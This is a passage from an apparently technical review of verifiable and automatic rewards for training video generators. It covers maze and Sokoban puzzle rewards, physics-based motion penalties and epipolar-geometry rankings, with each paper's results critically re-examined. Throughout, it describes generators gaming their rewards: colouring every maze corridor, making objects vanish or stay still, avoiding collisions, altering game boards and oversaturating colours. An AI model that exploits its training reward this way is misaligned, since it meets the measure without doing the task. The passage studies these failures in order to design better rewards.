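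The paper doesn't give the exact calculation for each part of the reward, so this example uses simple fractions to show how it works. The grid has 25 cells and four pairs of dots. In the first attempt below, three paths are complete and the yellow one stops two cells short of its second dot. In the next, two paths stop two cells short. In the last, the model has drawn nothing.

| Attempt | Valid paths | Dots preserved | Connected colours | Cells filled | Partial credit | Pass or fail |
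|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path incomplete | 3/4 | 8/8 | 3/4 | 23/25 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Two paths incomplete | 2/4 | 8/8 | 2/4 | 21/25 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Nothing drawn | 0/4 | 8/8 | 0/4 | 8/25 | 0.41 | 0 |

The first attempt scores 0.1125 + 0.35 + 0.225 + 0.184 = 0.87. A pass-or-fail reward would give all three attempts zero, and GRPO would have no training signal. With partial credit, the first attempt is above the group's average and the blank one is well below it, so training favours drawing longer and more complete paths. Giving the blank attempt 0.41 does little harm, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within the group.

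### Success rates and longer supervised training

Reward training improved all three success rates, but the model could reliably solve only the mazes. The team also trained the supervised model for five more passes over the solution videos to see whether more imitation would have worked as well as reward training.

| Model | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
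| Supervised, 5 passes | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Supervised, 10 passes | 69.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| VideoRLVR (5 supervised passes, then rewards) | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

On mazes, longer supervised training provided almost half of the gain. The remaining 3.2 points are about one and a half times the error expected from a test of 1,000 puzzles, if the two models' results are independent, so they could be due to luck. The advantages on FlowFree and Sokoban are several times larger than that error, so the choice of test puzzles is unlikely to explain them, although a second training run might give somewhat different figures.

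More imitation training had almost no effect on FlowFree and Sokoban. It teaches the model to match the solution video frame by frame, and a path with one missing cell matches almost perfectly but fails a rule check. This may explain why FlowFree successes tripled while the model's cell-by-cell agreement with the stored solutions rose only from 42.4 to 44.0 out of 100.

Even so, the trained model failed more than 90% of the FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles. Google's commercial generator, Veo 3.1, solved 26.0% of the mazes, 4.0% of the FlowFree puzzles and none of the Sokoban levels. Veo had not been trained on these drawings, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better at solving visual problems in general.

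The KL penalty was as necessary here as it was for images. In a run without it, the model coloured in every corridor of a maze, which earned the maximum reward because the walls were intact and the start was connected to the goal. The program read the picture correctly, but its rule didn't require a single path. The success test for mazes, as the paper describes it, has the same two conditions, so it might also pass such a picture. But the final model's higher success rate didn't come from colouring in every corridor, since 82.1% of the pixels it drew lay on the stored path, up from 80.2% for the supervised model.

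### When pass-or-fail rewards are enough

VideoRLVR repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. On mazes, the success rate rose steadily from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 steps, slightly higher than with partial credit. On FlowFree, it stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% throughout. The paper reports the same lack of improvement on Sokoban but gives no figures.

At a success rate of 66%, nearly every group of 16 videos will contain both successes and failures, so GRPO has differences to learn from. At 2.4%, about a third of groups would contain at least one success if all puzzles were equally hard (1 − 0.976¹⁶ = 0.32). That might have been enough to learn from, so the lack of any progress suggests that the successes were concentrated on a few easy puzzles and the rest produced only rewards of zero.

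Partial credit therefore seems to matter most when a model almost never succeeds. When the model succeeds fairly often, a pass-or-fail reward works just as well, is simpler to write, and gives the model fewer intermediate scores to exploit.

A second project supports the case for partial credit on harder tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, used the same base generator on videos in which a ball or other figure moves through a maze. A tracker follows the figure, and a program compares its route with the shortest one. The reward is

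R = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × correct steps + 0.2 × unchanged scenery.

The second part counts the correct steps before the first mistake. If the figure takes six correct steps out of ten, then makes a mistake, and 95% of the scenery is unchanged, the video's reward is 0 + 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49.

When only an exact match earned a reward, most videos scored zero and the model improved little. Rewarding only reaching the goal taught the model to take long detours. Credit for correct steps worked much better, even as the only reward. The scenery term stops the model from removing walls in later frames to clear a route.

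With the full reward, exact matches rose from 65.3% to 94.4% on three-dimensional mazes and from 38.9% to 90.3% on mazes with traps, but fell from 56.9% to 47.9% on mazes with curved paths. On Sokoban they rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but the share of scenery that stayed unchanged dropped from 94.1% to 73.0%. Some of the Sokoban gain may have come from the model altering the board, despite the reward term meant to prevent this.

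Both projects needed supervised training. When Liu and colleagues applied the reward directly to the original generator, it produced almost no exact matches and learned very little, even with partial credit.

### Does the skill transfer?

VideoRLVR also reports results on 50 tasks the model hadn't trained on, such as rotating a shape, completing a pattern or moving a book into a gap on a shelf. The tasks come from VBVR, a benchmark introduced in *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026). The model scored 60.2 out of 100, compared with 26.2 for what the paper calls a "5B baseline", an apparent improvement of 34 points.

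The baseline is CogVideoX1.5, a generator of about the same size. VideoRLVR differs from it in its base model, its supervised training on 30,000 puzzle videos and its reward training, and any of these could account for the higher score. Measuring the effect of reward training alone would require the score of the supervised model it started from. The paper's transfer table includes neither that model nor the original Wan2.2-TI2V-5B.

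The original generator may well have scored about as low as CogVideoX1.5, since neither could solve any of the team's own puzzles. But supervised training can produce a large gain on this benchmark without any reward training. The 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2's score rose from 32.9 to 61.0 after supervised training on the benchmark's own collection of puzzle videos. That training covered 100 kinds of task rather than three, so the result isn't a direct substitute for the missing comparison.

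There are other reasons to doubt that the reward caused most of the improvement. It raised success on the puzzles it was designed for by only three to six points, so it would be surprising if it added far more on tasks it never scored. The Wan-R1 models also transferred poorly. A model trained only on three-dimensional mazes matched the correct route in 94.4% of them, but in only 6.9% of mazes with curved paths and none of the ordinary flat mazes.

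At least one of the held-out tasks also resembles VideoRLVR's training puzzles. In it, an agent fetches a key and takes it through a maze to a door. The benchmark also gives partial credit, so a score of 60.2 does not mean that the model solved 60% of the tasks. In a similar key-and-door task, moving through the maze is worth 30% and collecting the key 35%, so a video can earn 65% without reaching a door.

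The missing comparison would be easy to run, because DarthZhu's *VideoRLVR* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers both the supervised model and the reward-trained one for download. Until somebody compares them, the result shows that the whole training process produces a model that does well on unfamiliar puzzles, but not how much the reward contributed.

### What the checks miss in an ordinary video

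Unlike puzzles, most videos that people request have no rules that define a correct result. In a clip of a man pouring tea in a café while rain runs down the window, an object detector could confirm that there is one man and one teapot, and text recognition could read the name on the menu. Neither would show whether his fingers close around the handle, the tea lands in the cup, his face stays the same, or the scene feels like a rainy afternoon.

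A reward that counts objects can miss visible faults in an image, because extra fingers or a bent tennis racket don't change the number of people or rackets. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses 202 pairs of images in which one is clean and the other has a visible fault, such as a distorted object. A reward that used the object detector Grounding DINO scored the clean image higher in 46 pairs, the faulty one higher in 13, and both the same in the other 143.

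When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on this reward, it made simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and its scores for beauty and human preference fell during training. However, its realism ratings on another benchmark, WISE, rose from 0.355 to 0.410. A detector reward can evidently improve some qualities it doesn't measure, but developers can't rely on this.

A check on the final result can also miss errors in the steps before it. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* describes a puzzle in which the video should test pieces one at a time until one fits a gap. The trained model sometimes imitated this trial and error and ended with the right piece, although the steps in between didn't follow the procedure. This might not matter much in a puzzle, but those steps are most of what people watch in an ordinary clip. A clip that ends with a cup on the table is of little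 use if the cup passes straight through a man's hand before it gets there.

Training on puzzles may also change a model's ordinary videos in ways that puzzle rewards don't measure. After supervised puzzle training, the larger Wan2.2 model's overall VBench score rose slightly, from 88.2 to 88.4, but its dynamic degree fell from 52.9 to 41.1. The drop is probably because most of a puzzle stays still while one part moves. The VideoRLVR paper includes no test on ordinary clips, so it is unclear whether its model also produces less motion after training.

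## NewtonRewards: scoring motion by the laws of physics

Some ordinary motion, such as the path of a thrown ball, has a correct result. While gravity is the only force on the ball, its acceleration stays constant. Le and colleagues used this law to build a reward called NewtonRewards, which measures the motion in a generated clip and penalises changes in acceleration.

### What people and VLMs can detect

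Le and colleagues argue that people and VLMs notice only large violations of physical laws. A viewer can see that a ball is hanging in the air, but probably not that its acceleration drifts by 10% as it falls. If so, training on such judgements would make motion look natural without making it correct. Le and colleagues offer no experiment to support this claim.

Later tests suggest that VLMs are poor at detecting violations of physical laws in video. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) shows a generated clip of a block sliding down a ramp, which looks fine by itself. In another clip, two blocks of different mass start together on identical ramps but reach the bottom at different times. They should arrive together, because mass doesn't affect their acceleration. *Principia* also tests four VLMs on simulated videos, some of which break relations of this kind. The best model was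 right 67% of the time, and most did little better than guessing.

*PhysicsLENS* (2026) compares ten VLMs with human judgements of 439 videos. It measures how often a model scores a plausible clip above an implausible one, so guessing gives 0.5. The VLMs averaged 0.53, and adding signals measured from the video raised this to 0.61.

The case against human judges is weaker. *PhysicsLENS* treats human judgements as the standard, so it can't show where they are wrong. *FluidGen* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that people immediately notice faulty motion in smoke and fire. People may well be good at spotting a flame that curls the wrong way but poor at estimating an acceleration. Errors that nobody can see also matter less in a film than in videos used to train robots or self-driving cars, which Le and colleagues give as one reason for their work.

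### Measuring a change in acceleration

A frozen network called RAFT estimates velocity as optical flow, in pixels per frame. Under constant acceleration, velocity changes by the same amount at every step, so

residual = next flow − 2 × current flow + previous flow = 0.

The penalty is the squared residual, which covers both horizontal and vertical motion. The examples below use one direction.

| What the object does | Three successive flows | Residual |
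|---|---|---|
| Speeds up steadily | 2, 4, 6 | 6 − 8 + 2 = 0 |
| Speeds up suddenly | 2, 4, 9 | 9 − 8 + 2 = 3 |
| Keeps the same speed | 4, 4, 4 | 4 − 8 + 4 = 0 |
| Has vanished | 0, 0, 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |

This calculation doesn't include the strength or direction of gravity, so a ball that falls at half the correct rate, or accelerates upwards, also gets a perfect score as long as its acceleration is constant. In these experiments, the correct acceleration comes from the first four frames of a simulated clip, which the generator receives as input. A smooth continuation of those frames keeps their acceleration.

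The rule also fails at an impact. An object dropped from 1.5 metres lands after about 0.55 seconds, roughly nine frames into a 32-frame clip. Landing changes its acceleration abruptly even in a perfect video, and the formula has no exception for this.

NewtonRewards may also penalise correct motion. Its formula holds for a single point on the object, tracked from frame to frame, but NewtonRewards uses the flow across the whole picture. If it subtracts these flow maps pixel by pixel, as the formula suggests, even steady motion is penalised. For example, if a ball 20 pixels wide moves at a steady 20 pixels per frame, a pixel in its path has flows of 0, 20 and 0 as the ball passes, which gives a residual of −40. A slower ball would receive a smaller penalty.

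### Keeping objects from vanishing

The penalty applies to a disappearing object only while it is disappearing. If its flows are 4, 6, 0, 0 and 0, the residuals are −8, 6 and 0, and every later residual is also 0. When Le and colleagues trained the generator on this penalty alone, it learned to make objects fade away or barely move.

They therefore added another penalty, which compares each generated frame with the matching frame of a simulated video:

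average over frames of ‖generated features − simulated features‖².

A frozen video network called V-JEPA 2 computes the features, which are lists of numbers that describe what a frame shows. If the object vanishes, the features no longer match and the penalty rises.

Le and colleagues call this a mass conservation reward, reasoning that an object's appearance gives clues to its material and so to its mass. The name is misleading because a hollow ball and a solid one with the same surface would produce the same features, and mass has no effect on acceleration in any of the motions they study. In practice, the penalty keeps the object visible and recognisable.

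The feature penalty prevented just over half of the collapse in motion. The average speed in the generated clips was 0.102 before reward training, 0.034 after training without the penalty and 0.071 with it, so the full method still reduced average speed by 30%. The paper doesn't give the average speed in the simulated videos, so it is unclear whether the slower clips are too slow or the original ones were too fast. Velocity errors fell slightly with the full method, which suggests that at least some of the slowing was a correction.

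### Five kinds of simulated motion

The team trained and tested on NewtonBench-60K, which has 50,000 simulated clips of everyday objects for training and 10,000 for testing. Each clip lasts two seconds and shows the scene from the side, with the camera fixed. Half of the test clips use conditions outside the training range.

| Motion | Conditions in training | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Free fall | From 0.5 to 1.5 metres | Greater heights |
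| Horizontal throw | 2 to 6 metres per second | Thrown from higher up |
| Parabolic throw | Launched at 15° to 75° | Launched at 75° to 90° |
| Sliding down a ramp | Slopes of 15° to 45° | Slopes of 45° to 60° |
| Sliding up a ramp | Starting at 3 to 4 metres per second | Starting at 4 to 5 metres per second |

Le and colleagues first fine-tuned Open-Sora, an open video generator, on the training clips. They then trained copies of this supervised model with different rewards. Both penalties are differentiable, so training could use their gradients directly.

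### The earlier PISA rewards

The rewards they compared against came from Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, which deals only with falling objects. The generator receives a picture of an object in mid-air and has to show it drop. Each reward compares the generated clip with a simulation of the same scene:

- The optical flow reward compares the movement of each pixel.
- The depth reward compares estimated distances from the camera.
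- The segmentation reward measures how much the object's outline overlaps with the simulated one.

Most of the improvement in that project came from supervised training on 5,000 simulated clips, which lowered Open-Sora's average position error on 361 real videos from 0.175 to 0.076. The flow and depth rewards each lowered it further, to 0.067. On simulated objects absent from the training data, the flow reward also reduced position error but nearly halved the overlap between the generated and simulated objects, from 0.129 to 0.071.

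The trained model had not fully learned how things fall. For heights and distances outside its training range, the average error in the time of impact roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. A single picture leaves the fall time uncertain, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. The PISA team trained a model on such scenes and generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures. In all 50 cases, the spread of fall times differed from the correct spread.

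PISA's rewards require a video to match one particular clip, whereas the constant-acceleration penalty allows any steady acceleration. The full NewtonRewards method combines the two ideas, because it adds a feature penalty that requires a matching simulation.

### Results on simulated and real videos

The table shows results for familiar conditions. Position, velocity and acceleration errors measure how the motion of the object's centre differs from its simulated path, and shape error measures the difference between the outlines. Lower is better for every measure except overlap, where higher is better.

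| Training | Position error | Shape error | Overlap | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.110 | 0.316 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| PISA optical flow | 0.104 | 0.296 | 0.118 | 0.280 | 2.72 |
| PISA depth | 0.108 | 0.311 | 0.115 | 0.288 | 3.47 |
| PISA segmentation | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.114 | 0.280 | 3.29 |
| Acceleration penalty only | 0.106 | 0.299 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
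| Feature penalty only | 0.111 | 0.320 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| NewtonRewards (both) | 0.096 | 0.293 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

NewtonRewards improved all five measures over supervised training, by an average of 9.75% (12.4% for position, 7.3% for shape, 14.8% for overlap, 5.9% for velocity and 8.5% for acceleration). PISA's optical flow reward improved them by an average of 7.2% (the paper reports 7.61%, which doesn't match its own figures). The feature penalty had almost no effect alone, so the gain depends on combining it with the acceleration penalty.

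PISA's flow reward gave a lower acceleration error, at 2.72 against 3.04, and the acceleration penalty alone gave a lower error still. But objects sometimes vanish in both models' clips, so a low acceleration error is not good evidence of correct motion. The measure is also very sensitive to jitter. At 16 frames per second, calculating acceleration from positions multiplies small errors by 256 or more. If positions are fractions of the frame, as the size of the position errors suggests, misplacing the object's centre by 1% in one frame can shift the estimated acceleration by 5.1. An object that hardly moves probably avoids much of this jitter.

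Under unseen conditions, NewtonRewards reduced position error by 7.0%, shape error by 7.4%, velocity error by 9.8% and acceleration error by 16.1%, and raised overlap by 2.7%. (The paper's text gives 9.79% for acceleration, but its table shows that this is the velocity figure.) The errors were still much larger than under familiar conditions, with an acceleration error of 5.16 compared with 3.04. The paper reports no results for the PISA rewards in this test.

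The gains were smaller on PISA's 361 real videos. Position, shape, velocity and acceleration improved by between 1.1% and 2.4%. Overlap rose by 19%, but only from 0.020 to 0.024. Reward training lowered the position error from 0.172 to 0.170. Both figures are close to the 0.175 that the PISA team measured for Open-Sora with no physics training. If the two teams calculated the error the same way, training on NewtonBench-60K barely helped with real falling objects.

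Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a human evaluation, so the results don't show whether viewers would notice the improvement or prefer the videos.

### How far "verifiable" applies

The reward applies an exact law of three-dimensional motion to two-dimensional video frames. Constant acceleration in the world appears as constant acceleration in the frame only if the camera is still and the object stays at about the same distance from it. NewtonBench-60K meets these conditions by design. In a clip of a ball thrown towards the camera, the ball appears to grow and its movement across the frame speeds up, so the reward would penalize a physically correct throw.

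RAFT can also mismeasure the movement of a blurred or plain surface, and V-JEPA 2 describes appearance without measuring any physical quantity. The feature penalty requires a simulated version of every training clip, which doesn't exist for most prompts. NewtonRewards therefore seems better described as automatic measurement than as verification.

### Collisions

Le and colleagues expect the approach to extend to any law whose quantities a network can estimate. Collisions are an obvious next case, but a penalty on changing acceleration would lower the score of a correct collision. *PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each object's path in the generated video with its path in a recorded one, for collisions, pendulums, free fall and rolling. The generator receives the first five frames of the recording, a tracking network finds the objects in the frames it generates,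 and the reward increases as their centres get closer to the recorded positions.

When the reward was a plain average of these distances, the generator learned to favour simple straight-line motion and avoid collisions. The team therefore gave more weight to frames around an impact, which a program detects from sudden changes in acceleration. This corrected the collisions in sample videos. The average distance from the recorded path was 15.0 pixels with the extra weight and 15.4 without it, a difference too small to reveal the problem on its own.

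Reward training reduced the distance from 46.3 pixels after supervised training to 17.3, and adding imitation of the recorded video for difficult clips reduced it further to 15.0. However, the test set contained only about 50 videos. The reward also depends only on the path, and in some clips a ball changed colour after a collision or an extra ball appeared.

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes this reward as resistant to hacking because physical laws cannot be "fooled". The avoided collisions contradict that, because the generator only had to produce motion that scored well on average distance, not fool a physical law.

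In *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) also use real videos as references, but for a wider range of scenes, including dominoes and robot arms. They train a generator together with a language component that rewrites the prompt to describe what should happen physically. Half of the reward measures whether the right parts of the picture move at the right times and how closely the pixels match the reference. The other half tracks points on the objects and compares the distances between them, including when they come closest.

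On Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark of real physical events, the model's score rose from 34.8 to 37.6 with supervised training and to 48.3 with the reward. The reward uses some of the same measures as the benchmark, which makes it easier to improve the benchmark score. A VLM not used in training also scored the final model higher, at 61.4 against 42.3 after supervised training. This supports the result, although VLMs are unreliable judges of physics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible outcome can score badly if it differs from the recorded one. For example, if a domino could fall either way, only the recorded direction would earn full marks.

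### Smoke, fire and moving cameras

Smoke and fire swirl and change constantly, so a reward that assumes constant acceleration doesn't suit them. Zheng and colleagues modified a video generator to predict a map of velocities along with each frame. They trained it on real footage and on simulated fluids, for which the true velocities are known. They then had it generate four clips for each input and used DPO on the best and worst, as ranked by a reward that combined thirteen measures. Eleven of these used the predicted velocities to check, for example, whether the flow is steady over time and has the variety of swirls expected in turbulence.

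Supervised training again produced most of the improvement. On real fluid recordings, a measure of how far generated videos differ from real ones fell from 569.7 to 192.1 with supervised training, then rose slightly to 199.2 after DPO. DPO raised image quality on other pictures from 0.428 to 0.463. The model also supplies the velocities that determine its own reward, so it could in principle learn to predict a convincing flow while generating an unconvincing picture. The team found the flow and the picture stayed consistent.

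Moving cameras remain difficult for rewards based on motion. A steady pan may do little harm to the NewtonRewards calculation. If it adds 5 pixels to every flow, then 2, 4 and 6 become 7, 9 and 11, and the residual is still 0. A shaky camera or a pan that starts suddenly would add errors unrelated to the object. A simple pan also doesn't change the distances between points that Hu and colleagues compare, but it does affect their measure of where motion occurs.

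*Principia* suggests another approach, which is to compare two objects in the same scene. For the blocks on matching ramps, the score is

1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂),

where t₁ and t₂ are their arrival times. Arrivals after 1.0 and 1.5 seconds score 0.8. The comparison needs no knowledge of the scale or the frame rate, and arrival times stay comparable when the camera moves, provided both objects remain in view. None of the six generators tested scored above 0.42 across the benchmark's eight kinds of motion, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Thozhiyoor and colleagues use these comparisons only for testing. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) likewise tests momentum and energy in generated vehicle crashes, after estimating real distances from single-camera video, but doesn't train a generator on the results. Epipolar-DPO does train on videos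 with moving cameras, using the geometry of the scene instead of the motion of objects.

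## Epipolar-DPO: ranking videos by their geometry

When a camera moves through a room where nothing else moves, the shape of the room limits where each object can appear in the next frame. Video generators often break these limits, for example by making a wall bend as the camera passes or a cupboard slide along the floor. In *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025) ranked generated videos with a classical test for such errors, then trained a generator on the rankings. Their method, Epipolar-DPO, uses no human labels and measures the errors without a neural network.

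### Two views of one scene

Suppose a photograph shows the tip of a church spire. The photograph fixes the direction from the camera to the tip but not the distance, so the tip could be anywhere along a straight line of sight. In a second photograph taken from off to one side, that line of sight would appear as a line across the picture, and the tip must be somewhere on it. If the tip is off the line, either the spire has moved or the two photographs don't show the same rigid scene.

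The line in the second picture is called the epipolar line. Its position depends only on the point in the first picture and on the two cameras, not on what the scene contains. Write a point in the first picture as x = (u, v, 1), where u and v are its horizontal and vertical positions, and the matching point in the second picture as x′. The epipolar constraint is

x′ᵀ F x = 0.

The fundamental matrix F is a 3 × 3 table of numbers that describes how the two cameras are related. Multiplying F by x gives the epipolar line, and the equation means that x′ lies on this line. The equation must hold with the same F for every point in the scene.

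Points in a generated video rarely fit exactly. The Sampson error, published in 1982, measures how far off they are:

(x′ᵀ F x)² / (a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²),

where a₁ and a₂ are the first two entries of Fx, and b₁ and b₂ are the first two of Fᵀx′. The top of the fraction measures how badly the equation fails, and the bottom converts this into roughly a squared distance in the picture.

If the camera slides sideways without turning, all epipolar lines are horizontal and the formula reduces to (v′ − v)²/2. A corner that moves from height 200 in one frame to 204 in the next has an error of 8, while one that stays at 200 has an error of 0, however far it moves sideways.

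Epipolar scoring misses this last case. Suppose the camera slides and a wall shifts by 10 pixels between the first and second frames, then by 10 more between the second and third. A window in the wall shifts by 10 pixels and then by 20 more, so it slides along the wall. But it stays on its epipolar lines, so both pairs of frames get a perfect score.

### From three videos to a training pair

The constraint holds only for static scenes, so the team used prompts that describe a still scene and a moving camera. A VLM rewrote them to ask for more difficult camera movements. Wan2.1 generated three videos for each prompt, because two were often too similar in their geometry to give a useful comparison. A program then scored each video in four steps:

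1. It takes frames at regular intervals and pairs each one with the next.
2. In each pair, SIFT, a hand-designed algorithm from 1999, finds distinctive points such as corners and matches them.
3. A procedure called RANSAC estimates F many times from small random sets of matches and keeps the estimate that agrees with the most points, so a few bad matches do little harm.
4. The program averages the Sampson error over the matched points and then over the pairs of frames.

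The video with the lower error becomes the winner of the pair. The team dropped videos with almost no motion and pairs whose errors were too similar. Text-to-video training started from 24,000 groups of three videos.

Kupyn and colleagues found that epipolar errors aren't comparable across different kinds of scene, but that they reliably rank videos made from the same prompt. This ranking is all DPO needs. They used Flow-DPO to train a small add-on to the network instead of all its parameters, and reduced the influence of the noisiest denoising steps, which determine the overall motion. Both choices were meant to preserve the generator's ability to show moving objects, since the training prompts included none.

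The rankings were fairly stable, with 98% staying the same when the team randomly shifted the matched points by 20 pixels and 82% when the shift was 40 pixels. The scores also separated the videos well, with a median error of 5.2 for real videos of static scenes, 7.4 for winners and 18.9 for losers. These errors are evidently on a different scale from the results below.

### What changed after training

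The main test used 400 videos with prompts written for two collections of static scenes.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampson error | 0.190 | 0.131 |
| Videos that people rated consistent | 54.1% | 71.8% |
| Comparisons in which people preferred the motion | 18.5% | 53.2% |
| Comparisons in which people preferred the picture quality | 15.0% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy of a 3D reconstruction (PSNR, higher is better) | 22.32 | 23.13 |
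| Dynamic degree, from 0 to 1 | 0.751 | 0.710 |

Epipolar-DPO used Sampson error to select its training pairs, so the 31% fall in that error is the least surprising result, and the human ratings are better evidence. The improvement was concentrated in videos that had been inconsistent before training, where people preferred the new version in 60.4% of comparisons and the original in 7.5%. The annotators paid attention mainly to jitter and visible faults, so their preference shows that the motion was steadier, but not that there was more of it.

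The reconstruction test is also fairly independent of the reward. The team built a 3D model from 80% of a video's frames and used it to predict the other 20%. The predictions were more accurate for videos from the trained generator, so its scenes were more consistent in 3D.

The gains were smaller when the generator started from an image, with the Sampson error falling from 0.215 to 0.197. Kupyn and colleagues attribute this to the image, which makes the possible videos more alike and so leaves smaller differences between them to rank.

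The training also helped with moving objects. On three general benchmarks, VideoReward scored the trained model's videos higher overall than the original's in about 58% of comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning on real footage of static scenes had the opposite effect, with win rates between 35% and 47%. The fine-tuned models reproduced the narrow range of scenes and camera movements in the footage.

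### Geometry against a human-preference signal

Kupyn and colleagues also trained a model on pairs ranked by VideoReward's motion score, which derives from human comparisons of generated videos. They then used VideoReward to compare this model and the geometry-trained model with the original generator. The model trained on the motion score won 61.3% of its comparisons, and the geometry-trained model won 64.3%.

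The geometric reward did at least as well as the other reward on that reward's own measure, but this was a small ablation on a subset of the data. If the test used 400 videos, chance would move each win rate by about 2.4 points, so the three-point difference may be due to chance. The training prompts also suited the geometric reward, because they described static scenes. The ablation compared the geometric reward with a reward model's scores rather than with new labels from people who had watched these videos.

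The paper gives the Sampson error of the model trained on geometry as 0.170 in a table but 0.131 in the accompanying text. The model trained on VideoReward's score has an error of 0.179, so the improvement is small by the table's figure and large by the text's. The main experiment also produced 0.131, so the text may be comparing a full training run with a smaller one. The table looks like the safer basis for a comparison, though the paper doesn't settle which figure is right.

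Another model was trained with MEt3R, a neural measure of whether two views agree. It matched the epipolar model on MEt3R's own score, and its Sampson error was 0.176. *EPIC*, a project on 360-degree stereo video (unrelated to the image method of the same name), also compared the two kinds of signal under DPO. Its epipolar reward mainly removed the worst failures, cutting the number of clips at the top of the error range from 35 to 11. MEt3R's ranking was less reliable because its score varied as much with a scene's content as with its geometry.

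### Still videos and oversaturated colours

A video that repeats one frame has no geometric errors, so a generator can lower its Sampson error by moving the camera less. When the only safeguard was removing near-static clips from the training pairs, dynamic degree still fell from 0.751 to 0.627.

The team therefore added a term to the loss that rewards variation over time:

−λ · (variance over time of the predicted clean video).

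The paper's formula for the clean video gives the noise instead, which is probably a misprint. With λ = 0.001, dynamic degree was 0.710, so the term prevented about two thirds of the drop. The Sampson error was 0.131 with the term and 0.127 without it.

The weight λ needs careful tuning. At λ = 0.00001 the term had almost no effect. At λ = 0.1 dynamic degree rose to 0.860, above its original value, but the Sampson error rose back to 0.192 and VideoReward rated the model's motion higher in only 23.5% of comparisons. Variance measures any change between frames, so jerky camera movement can raise it as easily as smooth movement.

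Other geometric rewards also favour nearly static videos. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) follows each pixel's motion forwards and back and checks that it returns to where it started, a test that nearly static videos also pass. Its second reward term keeps each video close to the one the generator would have made before training. DenseDPO showed that human labels can favour slow videos too, because fast clips had visible faults. A geometric score favours stillness even when the moving clip has no fault a person would notice, because every real measurement contains some error.

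The method of matching points also matters. When the team replaced SIFT with SEA-RAFT, a neural network that estimates optical flow, the trained generator won 80.3% of automated comparisons of visual quality, the highest figure of any version. But its scenes were oversaturated because the new score favoured strong colours. LightGlue, a neural point-matcher, found its matches in the clean areas of a damaged video, which made the measured error misleadingly low. SIFT spread its matches more evenly, and the team saw no comparable exploitation of it.

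A very low error can be a warning sign. DRO, which trains without a frozen reference model, reduced the Sampson error to 0.068, about half of what Epipolar-DPO reached in the same test, but its videos had strong artefacts. VideoReward still rated their visual quality above the original's in 65% of comparisons, so neither the geometric score nor the learned judge would have revealed the problem.

SIFT can mismatch points on repetitive surfaces such as brickwork, and it finds few points on plain walls or in blurred frames. A car driving through the scene also breaks the epipolar constraint, since no single F fits both the car and the street. If the training data included such scenes, the reward would penalise correct motion.

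### Rebuilding the scene

Several teams have since replaced the epipolar test with a 3D reconstruction by a neural network. *VideoGPA* (Du, Ye et al., 2026) and *VIGOR* (Yin, Shi et al., 2026) score a whole scene at once. *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn et al., 2026) and *GeoFlow* (Ackermann, Cai et al., 2026) also allow for moving objects.

| Method | What the reward compares | Moving objects | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
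| Epipolar-DPO | Matched points with their epipolar lines | No allowance | DPO |
| VideoGPA | Each frame with a picture redrawn from the reconstruction | No allowance | DPO |
| VIGOR | Tracked points with their positions in the reconstruction | No allowance | Supervised, then DPO |
| VGGRPO | Depth in each frame with depth in the reconstruction; also camera smoothness | Left out of the comparison | GRPO |
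| GeoFlow | Observed motion with the motion the camera alone would cause; also appearance | Judged mainly by appearance | GRPO |

VideoGPA gives ten frames of a video to VGGT, a pretrained network that estimates the depth of every pixel and the position of the camera. A program combines these estimates into one cloud of coloured points, draws the cloud from each camera position, and measures the error between the drawings and the original frames. The sliding window from the earlier example should raise this error, because no single position for the window fits all three frames. Du and colleagues also show a badly corrupted video that passed the epipolar test but failed theirs.

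The generator CogVideoX was trained on about 2,500 pairs. In a blind study, 25 people looked at sets of four videos made from the same image and picked the best. VideoGPA received 53.5% of the votes and Epipolar-DPO 22.4%, and the original generator and a supervised version shared the rest. This is good evidence in favour of VideoGPA, although the measured difference in geometry was tiny. The epipolar error fell from 0.585 before training to 0.545 with Epipolar-DPO and 0.539 with VideoGPA. The evaluation excluded static videos, so it can't show whether training made them more common.

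Yin and colleagues argue that comparing colours adds noise to the score. VIGOR instead tracks points through the video and measures how many pixels each one lies from the position the reconstruction predicts. It takes these points from areas that VGGT's internal attention marks as informative, which leaves out most sky and bare ground.

In training, VIGOR's reward did little better than the epipolar one. SSIM, a standard measure of reconstruction accuracy, was 0.7977 with VIGOR's reward and 0.7973 with the epipolar reward. The epipolar model had a slightly lower error on VIGOR's own pointwise metric (1.385 against 1.424). Kupyn and colleagues likewise found little difference between their reward and one based on VGGT. The case for neural reconstruction on static scenes therefore depends largely on VideoGPA's human study.

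VIGOR's results also show a tendency towards less motion. Supervised training on the highest-scoring videos cut dynamic degree from 27.3 to 15.6 out of 100, and DPO brought it back to 25.8. VIGOR's motion terms accounted for less than one point of that increase.

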